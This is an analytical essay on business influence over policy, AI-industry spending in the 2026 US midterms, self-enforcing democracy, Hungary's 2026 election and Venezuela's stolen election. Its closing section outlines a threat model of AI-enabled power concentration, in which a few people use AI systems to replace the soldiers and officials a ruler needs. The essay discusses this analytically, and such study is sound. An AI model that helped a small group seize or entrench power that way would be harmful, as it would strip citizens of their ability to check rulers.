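Adam Przeworski and Michael Wallerstein (1988) modeled the argument formally and found it only partly right. In their model, a government can tax what shareholders take out of their companies, exempt what they reinvest, and leave investment unharmed. But if shareholders expect the tax, they invest less until it takes effect. The danger to a reforming government therefore comes mostly before the reform, in a period that may well include an election.

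How much officials should fear a company also depends on whether it can leave. Officials often have only the industry's estimate of what a rule would cost, since a state legislator with two staff members is in no position to produce another. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Most of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions.

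Pepper Culpepper found in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2010) that managers also gain power when voters pay little attention. He compared how France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan made rules on hostile takeovers, in which a buyer acquires a company against its managers' wishes. Managers usually got the rules they wanted, whichever party governed, because hardly any voters cared. Managers also understood the subject better than politicians or reporters did, and governments often let small committees that included managers draft the rules. Managers did worse on subjects that angered the public, such as executive pay.

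AI has recently become a prominent public issue, but much of the law on it still gets little attention. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US House of Representatives, would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas. Which state laws survived could depend on how broadly a court read the word "developer", and candidates are unlikely to campaign on that question.

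Officials also depend on companies for knowledge and services. A regulator who wants to know what an AI model can do may have to ask the company that built it. Governments also buy surveillance and security systems from technology companies and, Veitch notes, are then reluctant to disclose how those systems work. He quotes a Palantir executive who said in 2021 that the software company aimed to become "the US government's central operating system". A big customer has power over its supplier only as long as it can switch to another without bringing its own offices to a halt.

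None of this makes business unbeatable. Companies often want different things, and a legislator who angers one may please its rival.

### Whose opinions become law

If business has this much power, we would expect policy to follow its wishes more closely than those of ordinary citizens. The best-known test is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They collected 1,779 survey questions asked between 1981 and 2002 about proposed changes to national policy, and recorded whether the government made each change within four years. For each proposal, they estimated support among people with median incomes and among people at the 90th income percentile, who stood in for the rich. They also recorded how many of 43 powerful interest groups were for or against it.

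On their own, the opinions of median earners predicted policy reasonably well. But once Gilens and Page accounted for the views of the well-off and of interest groups, support among median earners made almost no difference. Its coefficient fell to 0.03, compared with 0.76 for the well-off and 0.56 for the interest groups. The government adopted about 18% of the changes that only one in five well-off people favoured, and about 45% of those that four in five favoured. News reports on the findings called the United States an oligarchy.

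Critics objected that the two income groups mostly want the same things. The correlation between their opinions was 0.78, which makes it hard to separate their influence statistically. Omar Bashir (2015) showed that the test was prone to greatly underestimate the influence of median earners. Peter Enns (2015) pointed out that even where the two groups supported a policy to different degrees, they usually ranked policies in the same order. Policy therefore ended up about where it would have been if politicians had responded only to median earners.

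In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien looked at 1,779 proposals and found 185 on which a majority of the rich disagreed with a majority of the middle class. The rich got their way on 53% of these and the middle class on 47%.

Gilens and Page replied that citizens who get what they want only when richer people also want it don't have much power. They are right that agreement doesn't prove influence, but if the groups nearly always agree, the data also cannot show that median earners have no influence, which is the claim that made the study famous. The whole model also explained only about 7% of the variation in what the government did.

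The study is more useful on companies than on the rich. A household at the 90th percentile earned about $146,000 in 2012 dollars, which is comfortable but far below the income of someone who could buy a newspaper. Critics focused on the comparison between income groups, and their objections weaken the result for interest groups less. The positions of those groups had almost no correlation with the preferences of the median earner, and business groups appeared to have more influence than groups with mass memberships.

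The pattern also appears in other rich democracies. Lea Elsässer and Armin Schäfer reviewed the research in *Political Inequality in Rich Democracies* (2023). Most studies found that policy was closer to the views of better-off citizens, including in countries where campaigns cost far less than in the United States. Researchers agree less about the size of the gap and its causes. If the gap persists where money matters little in elections, campaign donations cannot fully explain it.

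### What the technology industry spent in 2026

The American midterm elections of November 2026 looked like a direct test of what donations can do. American law allows unlimited donations to super PACs, committees that can spend any amount on an election as long as they don't coordinate with a candidate. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million that AI companies, executives and investors gave to super PACs and related groups.

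The Leading the Future network wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that would override state laws. The opposing network, Public First, backed by the AI company Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Anthropic stipulated that the millions it gave could not be spent on elections, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million that could be (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*).

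Published totals for these groups differ by tens of millions of dollars. The highest total for Leading the Future comes from its own announcement, reported in Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The lowest comes from Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a tracker built on election filings. A Bloomberg count that NDTV Profit carried, along with Public First's own figure, falls between them. CNBC's count from filings, relayed in UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*, stops two weeks before the vote. The Straits Times' *US midterms* gives an early total for Musk, and Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk gave super PACs $486 million to back Republican candidates* (2026) gives a later one.

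| Who | Amount | What it appears to count | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | over $140 million | money the network said it had raised by April | Axios |
| Leading the Future | $80.8 million | money its super PACs reported receiving | Citation Needed |
| Leading the Future | at least $54 million | all spending | NDTV Profit |
| Leading the Future | $37.3 million | spending for or against candidates for Congress | Citation Needed |
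| Public First | over $63 million | its own count of midterm spending | NDTV Profit |
| Groups favouring safeguards | $39 million | spending on races for Congress to October 20 | UA.News |
| Elon Musk | $445 million | donations known on November 4 | The Straits Times |
| Elon Musk | $486 million | donations known in December | Hindustan Times |

Most of the gaps have ordinary explanations. The $140 million probably included pledges and money for an advocacy arm that doesn't have to name its donors. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, later backed out of a planned $25 million gift. The $80.8 million seems to count one transfer twice, since NOTUS reports that one of the network's super PACs received $5 million from another. Excluding that transfer, about $76 million came from outside the network, nearly all from the two founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and from Brockman and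 his wife.

Leading the Future ended the campaign with just over $20 million left, so it had spent about $55 million, close to Bloomberg's figure. The $37.3 million covers only direct spending on congressional races. It matches two separate press counts, of about $27 million in primaries and $10 million in the general election. The rest of the $55 million went on state politics, the advocacy arm and running costs. Public First's $63 million is harder to check, because the group chose what to include.

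Even the filings may not fully show how the money was spent. *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) describes a complaint to the Federal Election Commission in which Campaign Legal Center accused two of Leading the Future's super PACs of paying suppliers through shell companies to conceal what they bought. The allegation concerns what the money paid for more than how much there was.

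### The defeat of Alex Bores

Leading the Future's largest effort was against Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act, which regulates the most advanced AI models. In June he ran in the Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in Congress. The network spent about $8 million against him, and Public First's side spent about $15 million for him. He lost to Micah Lasher, 39% to 35%.

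It is unclear whether the industry's spending caused Bores's defeat. Outside groups spent $8 million against him but $15 million supporting him, and anyone who attributes the result to the spending against him must explain why the larger sum had less effect. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so voters did not replace Bores with an ally of the industry. But the margin was only four points, small enough that heavy advertising might have decided it. Kalla and Broockman found that campaigning had no average effect on votes in general elections, but they did find effects in some primaries, where voters can't simply follow party labels.

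Despite the victory, the race also mobilised supporters of regulation, and OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew his second gift.

### November's losses

In the general election, the network mostly backed candidates who were already safe. By late October, only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to Sledge. Leading the Future then spent heavily on one late race, supporting Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, a Republican in a state that Donald Trump had won by 18 points. It spent $4.8 million by most counts, or $5.2 million in later filings. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline" during the campaign.

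Musk, who also owns the social platform X, spent far more and did worse. He gave at least $215 million to help Ken Paxton, the Republican Senate candidate in Texas. Paxton received just under 43% of the vote, and his opponent used the donations against him. Two of the 40 candidates Musk backed with at least $100,000 won. Musk later said he would probably have spent less if he could do it again.

White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, concludes that the candidates AI and cryptocurrency super PACs helped elect would have won anyway, while most of the PACs' money in competitive races supported losing candidates. Leading the Future could still announce that 41 of its 48 candidates had won seats in Congress, compared with 10 of 17 for Public First.

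### Why the results do not show what money does

Those success rates reflect how each donor picked candidates more than what the donations achieved. If a group supports only candidates who already have an 85% chance of winning, about 41 out of 48 will win even if its advertisements have no effect. The group still has reasons to support likely winners, because they can give it access once they are in Congress. A donor who supports struggling candidates will have a low success rate even if every donation helps.

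The national swing was also very large. Democrats gained at least 45 House seats and nine in the Senate, amid anger about prices and a war with Iran. In PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* (2026), the main super PACs for Democratic candidates for Congress had 91% to 100% of their money on winners, and the Republican ones had 3% or 4%. The swing explains that gap better than any difference in the quality of their advertisements. Because Musk backed Republicans in a terrible year for them, his two wins out of 40 are little evidence of whether his money moved votes. It might have cut Paxton's losing margin, or widened it by giving his opponent something to attack.

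The results also show little about support for the donors' policies, because their advertisements often avoided the subject. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns. One praised a Democrat in Utah who had "fought back against MAGA", and another praised a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior", so a voter who liked either message was not endorsing any policy on AI.

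A super PAC can also influence legislation in ways that a count of its election wins doesn't capture. Leading the Future copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency group that used a huge fund to punish candidates who favoured regulation. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* repeats a remark to WIRED by the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the industry, that the aim was to "intimidate" lawmakers into keeping quiet. If that works, legislators never introduce the bill and the super PAC doesn't have to spend anything.

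A small threat could be enough to deter a legislator. Suppose a congresswoman is considering sponsoring an AI safety bill. She sees a 10% chance that the network would target her, and thinks this would lower her chance of re-election by 20 percentage points, so her expected loss is two points. If her next term is worth 100 to her and her discount factor is 0.8, that loss amounts to 1.6. If her voters hardly notice the bill, she drops it. If voters' support for the bill would raise her chance of winning by three points, that gain is worth 2.4, which is more than the expected loss, so she sponsors it despite the threat.

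By November, many members probably thought they were in the second position. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, said they would now fear voters more than the industry's money. Leading the Future's super PAC spent over $2 million to help elect Byron Donalds governor of Florida, and Donalds then supported the kind of state AI regulation its funders oppose. But members will fear voters only as long as voters keep paying attention, and Leading the Future says it will spend again in 2028.

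### What has reached the companies so far

Some states passed AI laws before the election. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. In Connecticut, the governor signed a broad AI law although the industry's trade group had asked him to veto it. In July 2026 Illinois enacted SB 315, which requires outside audits of advanced AI developers starting in 2028. These states show that companies can lose, but nobody will be able to judge the Illinois audits before the next presidential campaign is under way.

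The federal government chose a quicker, nonbinding method. On September 29, five weeks before the election, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which the companies promised internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". The public was alarmed about AI at the time, so fear of voters may have helped produce the accord. But it has no statute behind it, no agency to enforce it and no penalties, so a company that ignores it breaks no law.

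The main fight in Washington is over pre-emption, meaning a federal law that overrides state ones. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Trump then tried to act without Congress. An executive order in December 2025 set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband funds. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a theory that existing federal law already overrides some state AI laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a draft House bill in June 2026 would have frozen state laws for three years. In response, 203 state legislators signed a letter against the freeze.

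The election has already changed the leading bill. On November 19 Lori Trahan, the Democrat who co-wrote the FRONTIER Act, published an outline that would make federal rules a minimum and override only weaker state laws. Her Republican co-author had not agreed to it. Three days later the bipartisan National Governors Association asked Congress to preserve the states' authority, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. When the two sides debated the question in Washington on December 1, Fiefia, the Utah legislator, said that "Three years is a lifetime in AI", according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). There was still no federal statute at that point.

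Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so they must find four Republicans. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, which means winning over about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. The presidency is not on the ballot until 2028, and Trump cannot run again, so voters can put pressure on him only by threatening his party. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming Democratic committee chairs have lobbied against a special House panel on AI because it would take subjects away from them.

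The same arithmetic that makes it hard for Congress to pass strict rules on the industry, even if voters want them, also makes it hard for the industry to get Congress to abolish the states' rules, unless the two parties strike a bargain.

Investigations are easier than legislation because they need neither 60 votes nor the president's signature. From January, Democratic committee chairs can demand documents and make executives testify under oath, and several have promised to do so. A hearing can put a company's conduct in the news and on the record, where a court, a state attorney general or a candidate at the next election can use it, but it cannot fine the company or make it change a model.

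## Whether voters can remove a ruler who has tilted the contest

Every calculation so far rests on the assumption that an official who loses an election leaves office. A court or the national government would force out a defeated governor, but no higher authority in the country can evict a defeated head of government, who commands the army and the police.

### Why a loser ever leaves

Adam Przeworski argued in *Democracy and the Market* (1991) that a beaten party may accept defeat because it expects to win again later, while fighting would hurt it and might fail. He called democracy self-enforcing when each side keeps to the rules because it does better that way.

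Fearon (2006), in *Self-Enforcing Democracy*, set this argument out as a small model with two parties. Let e be a party's chance of winning any election, f its chance of taking power for good if it fights, and c the share of the country's wealth that fighting destroys. Both parties prefer elections to fighting when

**(1 − c) × f ≤ e ≤ (1 − c) × f + c.**

If e is below this range, the party would do better by fighting. If e is above it, its rival would.

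Suppose fighting destroys 30% of the country's wealth. If two parties are equally strong, elections survive as long as each wins at least 35% of the time. If one party has the generals' support and would win a fight 90% of the time, it prefers elections only if it wins at least 63% of them. A party that has just lost needs a better chance of winning, because it must wait a term before it can compete again. With a discount factor of 0.8, the minimum for equally strong parties rises from 35% to about 44%.

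Fearon objected that this explains why parties might take turns, but not why they would use elections to do it. They could toss a coin, which is much cheaper, or let one party govern and share out the benefits. If elections are worth their cost, they must restrain rulers in some way that a coin toss could not.

### An election as a shared signal

Citizens can bring down an abusive ruler if enough of them resist together, but anyone who resists alone may go to prison without changing anything. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) treats policing officials as this kind of coordination problem. A ruler can exploit it by robbing one group and sharing the proceeds with another, which then has little reason to help the victims. A constitution makes this harder if it leads both groups to expect that they will resist together when the ruler violates the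 rights of either.

Fearon added that citizens may not know what the ruler has done to everyone else. In his model, the ruler gives citizens shares of a fixed sum and keeps the rest. If each citizen sees only his own share, and small protests go unnoticed, the ruler can keep everything, because citizens never know when others are ready to protest.

Elections help voters in two ways against a ruler who has tilted the contest. People know when the next election is due, so they notice if the ruler cancels it or openly rigs it. The result also shows how many people privately oppose the government, so a ruler who loses and stays in office is defying a majority whose members know they are a majority.

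Soldiers and officials see the election result too. A colonel ordered to clear a square has to guess whether the other colonels will obey their orders, and he has more reason to doubt it if the president has plainly lost. In October 2000, after Slobodan Milošević refused to accept defeat in Yugoslavia's presidential election, hundreds of thousands of people filled Belgrade. Most of the police stood aside, and Milošević conceded the next day.

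*Information and Self-Enforcing Democracy* finds that protests after elections are more likely, and last longer, when international observers have criticised the vote. This is consistent with the idea that people need a credible public signal before they act, though severe fraud could also cause both the criticism and the protests.

The published version of Fearon's *Self-Enforcing Democracy* (2011) examines two threats to its argument. The first is that rulers who have the army behind them may choose force over accepting defeat, and may doubt any promise of good treatment once they are out of office. A party system in which today's losers can win later makes leaving easier to accept, but it also weakens voters' control, because rulers then have less to lose from defeat. The second threat is subtle fraud, which leaves citizens unsure whether the ruler lost. Organisations that can credibly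 report how discontented people are may reduce this problem.

### Acts that no later vote can punish

The deterrence condition, R ≤ δ × p × V, assumes that an abuse lowers a ruler's chance of re-election. If he puts loyalists in charge of counting the votes, his chance rises, so p, the drop in that chance, is negative. The threat of defeat would then not deter him even if he gained nothing else from the change.

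Suppose a ruler has a 40% chance of winning a fair election, and control of the count would raise it to 90%. If the next term is worth 100 to him and his discount factor is 0.8, a fair election is worth 32 to him and a rigged one 72. He will hold back only if he fears that judges, officials, soldiers or crowds will stop him. If being stopped would mean losing the office and a punishment he values at minus 100, the chance of being stopped has to be at least about 23% to deter him. If he is certain to lose a fair vote, that chance has to be at least about 42%.

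A ruler who has already stolen a great deal is even harder to deter, because he may be prosecuted once he leaves office and so has more reason to stay.

A government entrenches itself when it uses its power to make itself harder to vote out. It can redraw constituencies, appoint allies to courts and election commissions for terms that will outlast it, or abolish its leader's term limits. It can send public money to friendly media and prosecute rivals. It can also write its policies into laws that only a very large majority can repeal. Most of these steps are legal, or a government with enough seats can make them legal.

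Voters can still punish a ruler's attempt at entrenchment if the next election comes before it is complete, but they may not know which election will be their last good chance to do so.

### Coups, erosion and unfair elections

In a coup, a small group, usually of soldiers, seizes power at once. In gradual erosion, an elected leader weakens the checks on his power over several years, mostly through laws and appointments. The political scientist Nancy Bermeo argued in *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016) that open coups had become rarer since the Cold War, while gradual erosion had become more common.

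If Fearon is right, one reason for the change may be that everyone sees a coup on the same day. But they may still not resist it. When President Fujimori sent tanks to close Peru's Congress in April 1992, polls showed that most Peruvians approved.

When a government erodes democracy gradually, people have no obvious moment to resist. The government can defend each step as normal because other democracies also redraw constituencies and replace judges. People who protest at the first step look alarmist, but if they wait for proof, the government or its allies may already control the courts and broadcasters they were counting on.

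Erosion can lead to competitive authoritarianism, the term Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way introduced in 2002 for a regime that holds real elections on unfair terms. Opposition parties can campaign and may win, but the ruling party uses the state's money, media and courts against them. In an outright dictatorship, the ruler either holds no election or keeps serious rivals out of it.

### Whether voters punish their own side

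Voters could stop democratic erosion early if they abandoned leaders who tried it. Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik's *Democracy in America?* (2020) tested whether Americans would. About 1,700 people chose between pairs of imaginary candidates whose party, policies and personal details varied at random. Some candidates also took an undemocratic position, such as wanting to close polling stations in areas that supported the other party, ignore rulings by judges from the other party, or prosecute journalists who accused a politician of misconduct.

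On average, a candidate who took an undemocratic position lost about 12% of his vote. But this average includes contests in which voters could punish him without hurting their party or giving up their favourite policies. In realistic contests, where punishing him meant helping the other party, Graham and Svolik estimated that only about 3.5% of voters would do it. A candidate who expected 54% of the vote would still win with 50.5%.

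They also studied a real case. In May 2017, on the day before a special election for Congress in Montana, the Republican candidate, Greg Gianforte, assaulted a reporter. Many people had already voted by post, so Graham and Svolik could compare their votes with those of people who voted the next day. Gianforte won, but the assault hurt him in politically moderate precincts, though not in strongly partisan ones.

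Later work has supported Graham and Svolik's main finding but disputed their explanation. Svolik and colleagues (2023) ran similar experiments in seven European countries and again found that many voters put other things ahead of democracy, especially supporters of the illiberal right. Graham and Svolik assumed that voters recognise undemocratic conduct and accept it anyway. But Suthan Krishnarajan (2023) found, in the United States and 22 other democracies, that people tend to see an undemocratic act as more democratic when they like the politician's policies. If he is right, telling voters that their leader is breaking democratic rules will often fail because they will sincerely disagree.

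Another criticism is that choosing between invented candidates on a screen is a poor guide to how people vote. But Janet Malzahn and Andrew Hall found something similar in the 2022 American elections. Republicans running for statewide office who denied the result of the 2020 presidential election received about three percentage points less of the vote than other Republicans. Derek Holliday and colleagues (2024) found that few Americans in either party support politicians breaking the rules when asked directly. But most voters do not care enough about it to vote for the other side.

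So p is small but not zero for undemocratic acts, and three points can decide a close race. Graham and Svolik also found that voters punish more readily when the other candidate's policies are close to their own views. A ruler therefore has more to fear from a challenger his own supporters could accept than from one they detest.

### Hungary's unfair election

Viktor Orbán governed Hungary for 16 years from 2010, leading an alliance of his party, Fidesz, and the smaller Christian Democrats. *Observation of the parliamentary elections in Hungary* (2026), a report by the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE), describes how the alliance used repeated two-thirds majorities to rewrite the constitution and the electoral system. The alliance also filled the Constitutional Court, the prosecution service, the audit office and the media regulator with its appointees. Two-thirds rules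 normally force parties to agree, but a party that holds two-thirds of the seats on its own can use them to bind its successors. Parliament chose seven members of the election commission by a two-thirds vote, for terms running to September 2031.

In 2024, Hungary's parliament redrew more than a third of the single-member constituencies without an independent body, and in 2025 it abolished limits on campaign spending. A 2018 change had exempted state messages from campaign rules, so before the election of April 12, 2026, public money paid for mailings and billboards that echoed Fidesz. Officials also reportedly used a database from a public health campaign to send political messages.

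Much of the news coverage also favoured the government. On the main public television channel, the government and Fidesz together received about 65% of news airtime, and their coverage was mostly neutral or favourable. Tisza, the main opposition party, received about 29%, and its coverage was mostly unfavourable. State advertising supported many private outlets with the same bias, although two other national channels were more balanced. AI-generated videos attacking opposition politicians circulated online.

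ODIHR's *Statement of Preliminary Findings and Conclusions* (2026), from the election-monitoring office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, concluded that "there was no level playing field" and that the election commission refused to consider half of the complaints filed before election day, many on questionable technical grounds. But candidates could campaign freely. Observers rated voting positively in 99% of the polling stations they visited, and virtually all the counts they watched were sound.

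Orbán lost heavily. BTA's *Tisza Party Wins Hungary Election with Constitutional Majority* (2026) reported 138 of the 199 seats for Tisza with about 97% of the returns processed. Szakacs's *Magyar’s parliamentary majority in Hungary increases after final count* (2026) reported that the total rose to 141 after officials counted postal, transferred and foreign votes. Tisza overtook Fidesz in three constituencies during this stage. The final vote totals below come from Daily News Hungary's *Hungary election 2026* (2026), and the seats match the official results that PACE gives. Turnout was a record 79.56%.

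| Party | List votes | Share of list votes | Seats | Share of seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tisza | 3,385,890 | 53.2% | 141 | 71% |
| Fidesz and Christian Democrats | 2,458,337 | 38.6% | 52 | 26% |
| Mi Hazánk (Our Homeland) | 358,372 | 5.6% | 6 | 3% |

Orbán conceded that night and congratulated Tisza's leader, Péter Magyar.

### Why Orbán lost

PACE points to a stagnant economy, very high inflation and worsening public services. Fidesz's broadcasters could avoid reporting a corrupt contract, but their viewers still knew what food cost and how long they had waited at the hospital.

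Corruption hurt Fidesz as well, and in 2024 a scandal broke over the president's pardon of a man who had helped cover up child abuse. Magyar, a Fidesz member and the ex-husband of Orbán's former justice minister, broke with the party during the scandal. His centre-right party gave conservative voters a way to remove Orbán without supporting the left. Graham and Svolik's findings suggest that this would have made them more willing to punish him, though many may have voted because of prices rather than democracy.

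Magyar also travelled the country holding meetings, which made him less dependent on television. Online, Fidesz politicians posted much more than Tisza's candidates but drew fewer reactions. Several opposition parties stood aside, so voters who wanted change did not have to guess which party had the best chance of winning.

The electoral rules then magnified Tisza's lead. Hungary elects 106 members from single-member constituencies and 93 from party lists, with extra compensation for the largest party. These rules had helped Fidesz for years, but they help whichever party comes first, and Tisza won 96 of the 106 constituencies. If the three parties in parliament had split the seats in proportion to their list votes, Tisza would have had about 109, enough to govern but far short of the 133 needed to change the constitution.

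One election can't show how much each of these causes contributed. Tisza finished almost 15 points ahead, so it might have won without one or two of them. Economic trouble alone doesn't seem enough to explain the result, since voters also needed an alternative they trusted.

Hungary is strong evidence that a government can capture most of the media and the supervisory bodies and still lose an election. But before Orbán lost, he won three elections under rules his own majority had written, the last of them in 2022. The prospect of defeat did not stop him from tilting these elections, and fairer ones might have removed him years earlier.

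Orbán's removal also depended on an honest count and on his accepting defeat. He had tilted what voters heard and how their votes turned into seats, but observers found almost no fault with the counts they watched. His 15-point loss was hard to dispute, and nobody knows whether he would have accepted a loss of half a point.

### What the winner did with a two-thirds majority

Magyar took office in May with the same power to change the constitution that Orbán had used. His government ended the state of emergency under which Orbán had ruled by decree. It also began to reform public broadcasting and closed the Sovereignty Protection Office, which critics said had intimidated journalists and campaign groups. These changes make Magyar's government, and any that follows it, easier to criticise and remove.

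Other changes fall mainly on Magyar's opponents. In June, parliament limited prime ministers to eight years in office, counting time served since 1990. This currently excludes only Orbán, as the pro-Fidesz newspaper Magyar Nemzet complains in *Magyar Péternek a jog csak a politika szolgálóleánya* (2026), though it will also bind Magyar if he keeps winning. The newspaper also objects to a 12-year limit for members of parliament that applies from the 2030 election. By its count, the limit will bar half of the current opposition members and none of Tisza's. Tisza is so new that it could hardly have members with 12 years' service, but the government knew this when it wrote the rule.

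The 12-year limit was part of a constitutional amendment that parliament passed on July 13 by 139 votes to 6, while Fidesz boycotted the session. The amendment's main purpose was to remove the president, Tamás Sulyok, an Orbán-era appointee who could have sent the government's bills to the Constitutional Court. ABC News' *Hungary passes constitutional amendment to remove Orbán-era president* (2026) reports that Magyar cited his large victory as a mandate for the removal, which he had promised during the campaign. Sulyok objected to the amendment but signed it. His term ended on July 19, according to Infostart's *Vizsgálódik Magyarországon a Velencei Bizottság* (2026).

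The amendment also removed several constitutional judges by setting an age limit of 70. In September a parliamentary committee backed only Tisza's nominees for the court and rejected five from Mi Hazánk, as HírTv's *Toroczkai László* (2026) reports. Fidesz refused to take part and called the new system illegitimate, in a statement in Infostart's *A Fidesz-frakció nem vesz részt az új alkotmánybírák megválasztásában* (2026). Fidesz was in a weak position to complain about the use of an age limit to remove judges, because Orbán's government had lowered the retirement age for ordinary judges from 70 to 62 in 2011. The European Court of Justice ruled the following year that this was unlawful.

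Outside bodies have been slow to judge the amendment. The European Commission said it would assess the change as part of the wider reforms, according to Népszava's *Az Európai Bizottság figyeli Magyarország tevékenységét a jogállamiság helyreállítására*. In May, Sulyok had asked for an opinion from the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law. It first planned an urgent review, then postponed the matter to October and later to its session of December 11 and 12 (Sereg, 2026, *Egyre több a kérdőjel Sulyok Tamás ügyében, a kormány lépése is bekavart*), almost five months after Sulyok left office.

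Magyar's supporters have a reasonable argument for moving fast. If a defeated government's appointees can block its successor for years, voters have replaced the ministers but not the people who hold much of the power. Leaving all of Orbán's appointees in place would have rewarded him for entrenching them. But if the new government replaces them with its own choices, using only its own votes, the next party to win two-thirds of the seats can do the same.

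The government's changes are better judged by whether they make Tisza harder to remove than by the motives behind them. The limit on prime ministers makes Tisza easier to remove. A Constitutional Court chosen largely by one party could make it harder to remove, and so could the electoral rules that gave Tisza 71% of the seats. PACE has recommended overhauling those rules in consultation with the other parties. Magyar announced in September that work had begun on a new constitution, and Fakti.bg's *Péter Magyar begins new Hungarian Constitution* (2026) reports that he plans a referendum on it in the summer of 2027. The case that Tisza is restoring democracy will be much stronger if the draft removes some of the party's present advantages.

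Future Hungarian leaders will also notice what happened to those who lost. N1's *Prvih šest mjeseci Magyarove vlasti*, a review of the government's first six months, describes investigations of several former ministers and a former governor of the central bank. One of the former ministers, Miklós Seszták, is a suspect in a bribery case in which investigators seized cash worth about €18 million. He denies wrongdoing. Prosecuting corruption should deter officials from stealing, but it also gives those who have already stolen more reason to resist leaving office. Courts that both sides trust would reduce this danger, because leaders who had not broken the law would have less to fear from losing.

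### Venezuela's stolen election

Nicolás Maduro clearly lost Venezuela's presidential election of July 28, 2024, but refused to leave office. His government had barred the most popular opposition politician, María Corina Machado, from running, so she campaigned for a little-known retired diplomat, Edmundo González. The electoral authority announced that Maduro had won with about 51% of the vote, but it never published results from individual polling stations.

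Venezuelan voting machines print a tally at the end of the day, and party witnesses may take a copy. As the opposition had planned, volunteers collected tallies from more than 80% of the machines and put them online. These tallies showed González winning about 67% to 30%. The Carter Center, an American organisation that had observed the vote, said the election could not be considered democratic.

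By Fearon's reasoning, this should have been an ideal signal. The whole country could look up the result, and people protested in many cities. But the army's leaders declared their loyalty to Maduro, security forces arrested around 2,000 people, and González fled to Spain. Maduro began a new term in January 2025 and held power until American forces captured him a year later. His vice-president then took over.

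Public knowledge of the result was therefore not enough to remove Maduro. The generals had prospered under him and could expect a new government to investigate them. The opposition offered guarantees to people who changed sides, but a general who accepted would have had to trust politicians he had helped to persecute. Fearon identified this problem in cases where the ruling faction controls the army.

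Orbán controlled much of what Hungarians heard about him, but he did not try to make soldiers and election officials defy the result. Maduro tried this in Venezuela, and enough soldiers and officials obeyed. If AI let a ruler automate his army and civil service, he might not need their obedience.

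## What changes when AI can replace the people a ruler needs

A ruler who depends on soldiers and officials, as Maduro did, has to reward them and can never be sure they will keep obeying. Some researchers worry that a future ruler may not need such people. They call this danger AI-enabled power concentration, in which a small group gains largely unchecked power because AI systems do work that used to require many people to cooperate.

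Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) set out one version in *AI-Enabled Coups*, which is about small groups using AI to seize a government. Hadshar covered more ground in 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, her profile of the problem for that careers-advice charity. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a slower process in which people lose influence although nobody plans it. Applied to elections, their arguments come to this:

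1. Holding power has always taken many cooperating people, and any of them could refuse.
2. Capable AI systems could do the work of soldiers, officials, analysts and employees.
3. A few people may control the strongest systems.
4. They may act out of public sight, or before voters get a chance to respond.
5. Elections could therefore continue without constraining anyone.

### Why rulers have needed so many people

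A president who gives an illegal order needs officers to pass it on, soldiers to act on it, and clerks to keep paying the soldiers. Large projects depend on people too. Hadshar's profile notes that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and that Amazon needs 1.5 million. Whoever runs something that large has to convince the workers that it is good, or at least acceptable.

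Governments also need citizens to pay taxes, do useful work and mostly obey the law without being forced to. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may do even more than elections to make governments act as people want. It is harder to notice than a vote because every government so far has had it.

This check is unreliable, since soldiers and clerks have carried out some of the worst orders in history. But a ruler still has to win their obedience with money and promises, somebody may leak his plans, and he has to avoid anything that would turn too many of them against him. No constitution requires a government to keep needing people, and a 2026 LessWrong forum post, also called *Extreme power concentration*, points out that nobody designed this check.

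Earlier machines took over particular jobs, such as weaving, and left people to do the rest. AI companies are trying to build systems that can do nearly all the work people do. If they succeed, an owner of such systems could add AI workers by buying more computing power, and could train them to pursue his goals.

The strongest AI systems already come from a few companies. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces in 2025. The figure comes from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic. Companies also use some models internally without releasing them, so the public may not know how capable the best ones are.

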